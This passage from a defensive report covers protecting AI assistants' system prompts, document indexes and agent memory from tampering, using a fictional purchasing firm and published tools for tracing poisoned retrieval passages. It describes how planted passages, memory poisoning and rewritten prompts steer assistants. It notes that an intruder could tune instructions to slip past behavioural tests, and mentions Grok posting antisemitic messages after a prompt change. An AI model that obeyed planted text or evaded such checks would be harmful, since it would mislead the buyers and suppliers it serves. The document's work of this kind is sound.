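The software that checks Corley's hinge order relies on the supplier register, the approval limit and the system prompt. If an intruder puts a false account number into the register, the software will accept it, because the payee field takes whatever the register contains. Brackwell therefore has to protect its stored text as well as restrict what the model can do with it.

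### The Clark-Wilson model

Biba's rules make it hard to turn a supplier's email into an order. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model closer to how businesses work. They argued that research on data security had favoured secrecy, the main need in defence, over the integrity that commerce needs. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists three parts of their policy: separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

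A well-formed transaction is an approved procedure that takes data from one valid state to another, and nobody may edit the data in any other way. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment must also record what it was for, so that the accounts still balance. Separation of duties divides a process so that no one can complete a fraud alone. For instance, one clerk orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays only if the order, delivery note and invoice agree. The audit trail records enough about each step for someone to reconstruct it later.

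Clark and Wilson defined each permission as a combination of a person, a procedure and the data the procedure may change. They also required an approved procedure to either turn outside information into valid data or reject it. The table applies their model to Brackwell's system prompt and the index its assistant searches.

| Part of the model | System prompt | Document index |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | The live prompt and settings | Passages and their labels |
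| Outside information | A proposed edit | A file that a supplier uploads |
| Approved procedure | A release program that checks for approval and publishes the edit | An import program that checks the file's origin, splits it up and labels each passage |
| Separation of duties | The author of an edit can't approve it | Whoever approves a supplier's account can't change its certificates |
| Validity check | The live prompt matches the approved one | Every passage matches a stored file |
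| Audit trail | Edits, approvals and releases | Imports, changes and deletions |

### Permissions, review and signatures

An assistant needs to read its system prompt but doesn't need to change it. If Lilli's application had used a database account that could read the prompts but not change them, CodeWall's attack couldn't have rewritten them through that account. The attack could still have exposed the prompts and the chat messages, because the application had to read both.

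Version control keeps every version of a prompt, with its author and date, and can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. xAI already had a review process in 2025, but its reviewers missed the February change to Grok's prompt, and someone bypassed the process in May. Review works only if nobody can change the live prompt without it, so the release program has to reject any version without a recorded approval. At Amazon, requiring a second approval would have given someone a chance to stop the outsider's code before its release.

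Software can also check that a prompt is still the one somebody approved. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and there is no known practical way to write another text with the same one. Brackwell can save the hash when a manager approves the prompt, and have the software recalculate it whenever it loads the prompt. But an intruder who can write to the database might replace the saved hash too. A digital signature prevents this, because creating one requires a private key that the manager keeps elsewhere, while the software needs only a public key to check it:

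signature = sign(private key, hash(text))

check(public key, text, signature) = valid or invalid

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, applies this idea to human approval. An agent may edit a build file, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the exact bytes the person read, so any later edit invalidates it. Brackwell could do the same with the haulage firm's tool description, so the assistant stops using the tool if the firm rewrites the text.

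A signature check would probably have blocked a rewritten prompt at McKinsey, unless the intruder could also reach the signing key or disable the check. It wouldn't have stopped an xAI employee who was allowed to sign prompts alone, though requiring two people's signatures might have. It also would have accepted the old instructions that xAI accidentally brought back in July 2025, because a signature on them would still have been valid. To prevent this, the signature has to cover a version number, and the software has to check that number against the current version.

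### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true.

| Document | Signature check | Is the figure true? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's report: 30,000 openings, signed by the laboratory | Valid | Yes |
| The same report after Corley changes the figure to 80,000 | Invalid | No |
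| Corley's own statement: 80,000 openings, signed by Corley | Valid | No |
| An unsigned scan of the genuine report | Nothing to check | Yes |

Signatures would expose the forged test report described earlier, because the supplier couldn't sign as the laboratory. If a supplier lied in its own name, a signature wouldn't reveal the lie, but it would let Brackwell prove who made the claim. A rule that accepted all signed documents and rejected all unsigned ones would admit Corley's false statement and exclude the genuine scan.

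### Labels that survive rewriting

A label on a file is of little use if the import program drops it when splitting the file into passages. Each passage needs its own record of who wrote it, how it arrived and which file it came from. A model's summary of several passages needs the labels of all of them. With such labels, the assistant's summary of the inbox, and a memo that a buyer drafted from it in the same software, would have shown that the claim about Dunmore's certificate came from Corley. If she typed the memo in another program, it would not show the source unless she named it herself.

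Checking a summary's content does not replace labelling it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory laundering", in which a summary looks clean but still carries the influence of what it summarises. Across 200 runs, a toxicity filter passed every summary of a hostile conversation. But agents that read those summaries wrote replies with an average toxicity of 0.141, compared with 0.001 for agents that read summaries of neutral conversations. The experiment measured hostility rather than false claims, but a summary of an attack might similarly remove the signs that a filter looks for.

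*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) warns that attackers may also manipulate the record of where a memory came from. Its proposed system draws on Biba and Clark-Wilson. An entry from an untrusted source can't authorise an action unless at least two independent parties support it, for example through separate authenticated channels. Corley's email and the buyer's memo should fail this test because the memo repeats the email, but the software has to detect the repetition.

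### Noticing a change

CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace would be false in a system with an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not edit or delete them. To make tampering visible, each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

hashₙ = hash(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone alters an old entry in a hash-chained log, every later hash changes, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere will notice. Such a log could have shown whether anyone altered Lilli's prompts during the two or more years when McKinsey's tests missed the flaw.

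Brackwell can also look for changes in behaviour by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions every night. It should compare decisions, such as which supplier the assistant recommends, because the wording may vary even when nothing has been changed. A few questions about baseball could have revealed the May change to Grok. An instruction with a narrower effect is harder to find. If it affects 1% of possible questions, 50 random test questions have about a 39% chance of including at least one affected question, and 300 have about a 95% chance.

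Choosing the test questions deliberately would be more efficient. An instruction to favour one hinge maker whenever its price is within 10% of the lowest would change answers only when prices are close, so the set should include a close price comparison for each regular supplier. The questions also need protection, since an intruder who could read them could write an instruction that leaves those answers unchanged. *AI Insights* recommends automated, continuous testing and warns that safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version to another. There seems to be little published evidence on how many altered prompts such tests would catch.

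### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose a buyer reports that the assistant recommended a hinge that soon broke. If the software logged the passages it gave the model, Brackwell has only a few to examine. It still has to work out which one caused the answer and whether the store contains others like it.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a tool for finding the planted passages behind a wrong answer. Given a question and the wrong answer a user reported, it retrieves the five most relevant passages, asks a model whether each one encourages that answer, and removes those that do. It repeats the search until it has found five harmless passages. In tests of three attacks on three databases, it classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless passages and missed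 at most 3.2% of the planted ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% against attackers who knew how the tool worked.

Several of the same researchers later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it against planted passages that make a system refuse to answer. After the tool cleaned the database, these attacks still succeeded between 55% and 97% of the time. RAGForensics looks for passages whose meaning matches the reported answer, but a passage can cause a refusal without resembling one.

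Their replacement, RAGOrigin, scores each candidate passage on three measures: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. After converting the measures to a common scale, it averages them:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) ÷ 3

The software then sorts the candidates into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as planted. On five databases of between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless candidates and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. Removing the flagged passages cut the success rate of every attack in the main tests to 1% or less.

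In both studies, the researchers planted the passages themselves, so they knew an attack had caused each wrong answer. A user's complaint could be about a model error that no attack caused. RAGForensics can check for this by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, planted text probably didn't cause it.

RAGOrigin's tests also assumed that users report errors honestly. RAGForensics checks whether a passage encourages the reported answer, not whether that answer is false. A supplier who could report correct answers as wrong might therefore get a rival's genuine certificate removed. A person should check flagged passages before deleting them.

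Other tools try to trace with less computation or more precision. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved passages, so another model doesn't have to check each passage. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to locate the altered characters within a document, so a company could correct one false figure and keep the rest of the report.

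The evidence for these tools comes mostly from their designers' own tests. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, warns that tracing can become less accurate when attackers paraphrase planted text or when harmless and planted documents reinforce each other. It adds that many methods lack formal guarantees and that researchers have no standard measures for comparing them. Earlier results for filters are also discouraging. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a filter that caught every attack in a fixed test, but also cites adaptive attacks that made document detectors miss up to about 96% of planted documents. Even a perfect tracing tool would identify only the passage. Brackwell would still need its import records to find out who had added it.

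### Removing planted text and repairing the damage

Deleting a planted entry from an agent's memory often corrects later answers. In *MemPoison*'s tests, deleting the entry and searching the memory again restored more than 90% of the affected answers at each of three difficulty levels. The researchers already knew which entry to delete. To help find unidentified planted entries, *MemAudit* ranks entries by how the agent's behaviour changes without them and how unusual they look beside the rest.

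*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that traces of a deleted entry can remain in summaries, search indexes and copies. Deletion itself can also be difficult. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports that the memory system Cognee doesn't reveal its entries' internal identifiers when it saves them, so an outside program can't delete individual entries. Munirathinam proposes a common format for memories that can record each entry's source. In a benchmark Munirathinam also designed, this record did more than anything else to help recover a poisoned memory.

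Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, studied how to repair what an agent did after reading a faulty entry. Their software records which memories, claims and tool results each step used. Once someone identifies the faulty entry, the software uses this record to find everything that depended on that entry. It keeps any step that also cites an unaffected source, isolates unsupported memories and reruns only the steps that could affect the final answer.

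In 150 constructed cases, this method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, versus 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a model judged what to repair. It kept every sound memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, versus 12.1% for the alternative. On 50 cases adapted from longer tasks, the method recovered the answer 68.0% of the time, versus 54.0% for the next best method, and the failure recurred 5.9% of the time.

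The method takes less work partly because its check is lenient. It keeps a step that cites at least one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the step. A memo that repeated Corley's rumour and also quoted a genuine price list might therefore remain in use. The method also can't undo actions outside the system. If the assistant has already told Dunmore that it isn't certified, someone at Brackwell has to apologise and reopen the bid.

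Brackwell needs a log linking each answer to the prompt version, passages, memories and model behind it, so that it can find every decision that planted text might have affected. A changed system prompt could have affected any answer given while it was live, whereas a forged report could have affected only answers that used it or something derived from it. Suppose the assistant made 600 recommendations while the report was in the store, and 40 of them drew on it. Brackwell could rerun those 40 without the report and have a buyer first review the ones that change. The reruns would be only a guide, since a model can answer the same question differently and its developer may have replaced it since. Jon Iwry recommends in an article for Wharton that companies be able to roll back unauthorised changes to prompts, but restoring the old prompt doesn't correct advice that people have already acted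 on.

### Official advice and legal duties

Most official guidance on these controls is voluntary. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers data used to train and operate AI systems. The agencies advise organisations to track where data comes from, verify it with hashes, sign the original and each revision, and keep an append-only record of changes. Brackwell could apply all of this to its document store, but the guidance doesn't require it to.

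NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its August 2025 proposal included separate versions of the controls for single agents and for groups of agents, and in January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents. Following the controls is voluntary for most private companies.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists prompt injection and weaknesses in retrieval among the main risks to language-model applications, and memory poisoning among the risks to agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a control from an OWASP standard that requires application logic or a policy engine, and "never" the model, to enforce access decisions. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has entries for RAG poisoning, memory poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration. These entries help companies describe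 incidents consistently but impose no duties.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) postponed this requirement. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

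The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists both dates above the text. If Brackwell used AI to screen job applicants in the EU, the 2027 date would probably apply to that system. Its purchasing assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

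It isn't yet clear what compliance will involve. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies gaps and unclear terms in the requirements. Article 15 mentions attacks on training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not retrieved documents or stored memories. Lawyers might also dispute whether a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an "unauthorised" third party, since applicants are entitled to submit CVs.

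Technical standards should eventually settle some of these questions, and companies that follow the official ones will be presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

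### Old failures or a new kind of risk

Security specialists disagree about whether attacks on AI systems require new controls. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* describes the Lilli breach as "a conventional application security failure" with consequences specific to AI. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, agreed in The Stack that the flaws were classic, but argued that traditional security frameworks have no category for the risk of an attacker silently rewriting a system prompt. *AI Insights* calls prompt attacks "fundamentally different" from traditional risks because they exploit a model's cognitive and generative abilities.

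Rai's claim about missing categories is too strong, because a system prompt fits Clark and Wilson's category of protected data well. The documented cases also involved ordinary weaknesses. McKinsey had an SQL injection flaw, someone at xAI bypassed a review, and Amazon had issued a token with excessive rights. Known controls could have prevented these failures or limited what an intruder could do.

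Prompts are harder to review than ordinary code. A reviewer could easily have approved the July 2025 instruction to match a conversation's tone without foreseeing that Grok would post antisemitic messages. Reviewing a prompt therefore has to include testing how the model behaves with it, though tests cover only the situations someone thought to try.

The argument for new controls is stronger when outsiders are allowed to write the text. Clark and Wilson require an approved procedure to either validate outside information or reject it. A programmer can write a procedure that checks whether a price is a number within a certain range, but nobody knows how to write one that accepts every honest email and rejects every deceptive one. Nobody can certify a language model as the approved procedure either, while planted text can still change what it does.

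In Måløy's attack on Copilot, the user was allowed to open the Word document and Copilot was allowed to edit the report, so stricter permissions on either file might have blocked ordinary work without stopping the attack. Corley and the companies that put promotional requests behind summary buttons didn't break into anything either. Preventing these manipulations requires limiting what a model can do with outside text and labeling that text so that the labels survive when the model rewrites it. The principles behind these measures date from the 1970s, but developers of earlier software rarely had to apply them to a program that paraphrases everything it reads.

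Skills, rule files and tool descriptions fall between the two groups, because a company chooses to install text that a stranger wrote. Hashes and approved lists work well if all the harmful text is in the package. They would have failed with money-radar, because its publisher could have changed the products the agent recommended without changing the instructions or their hash.
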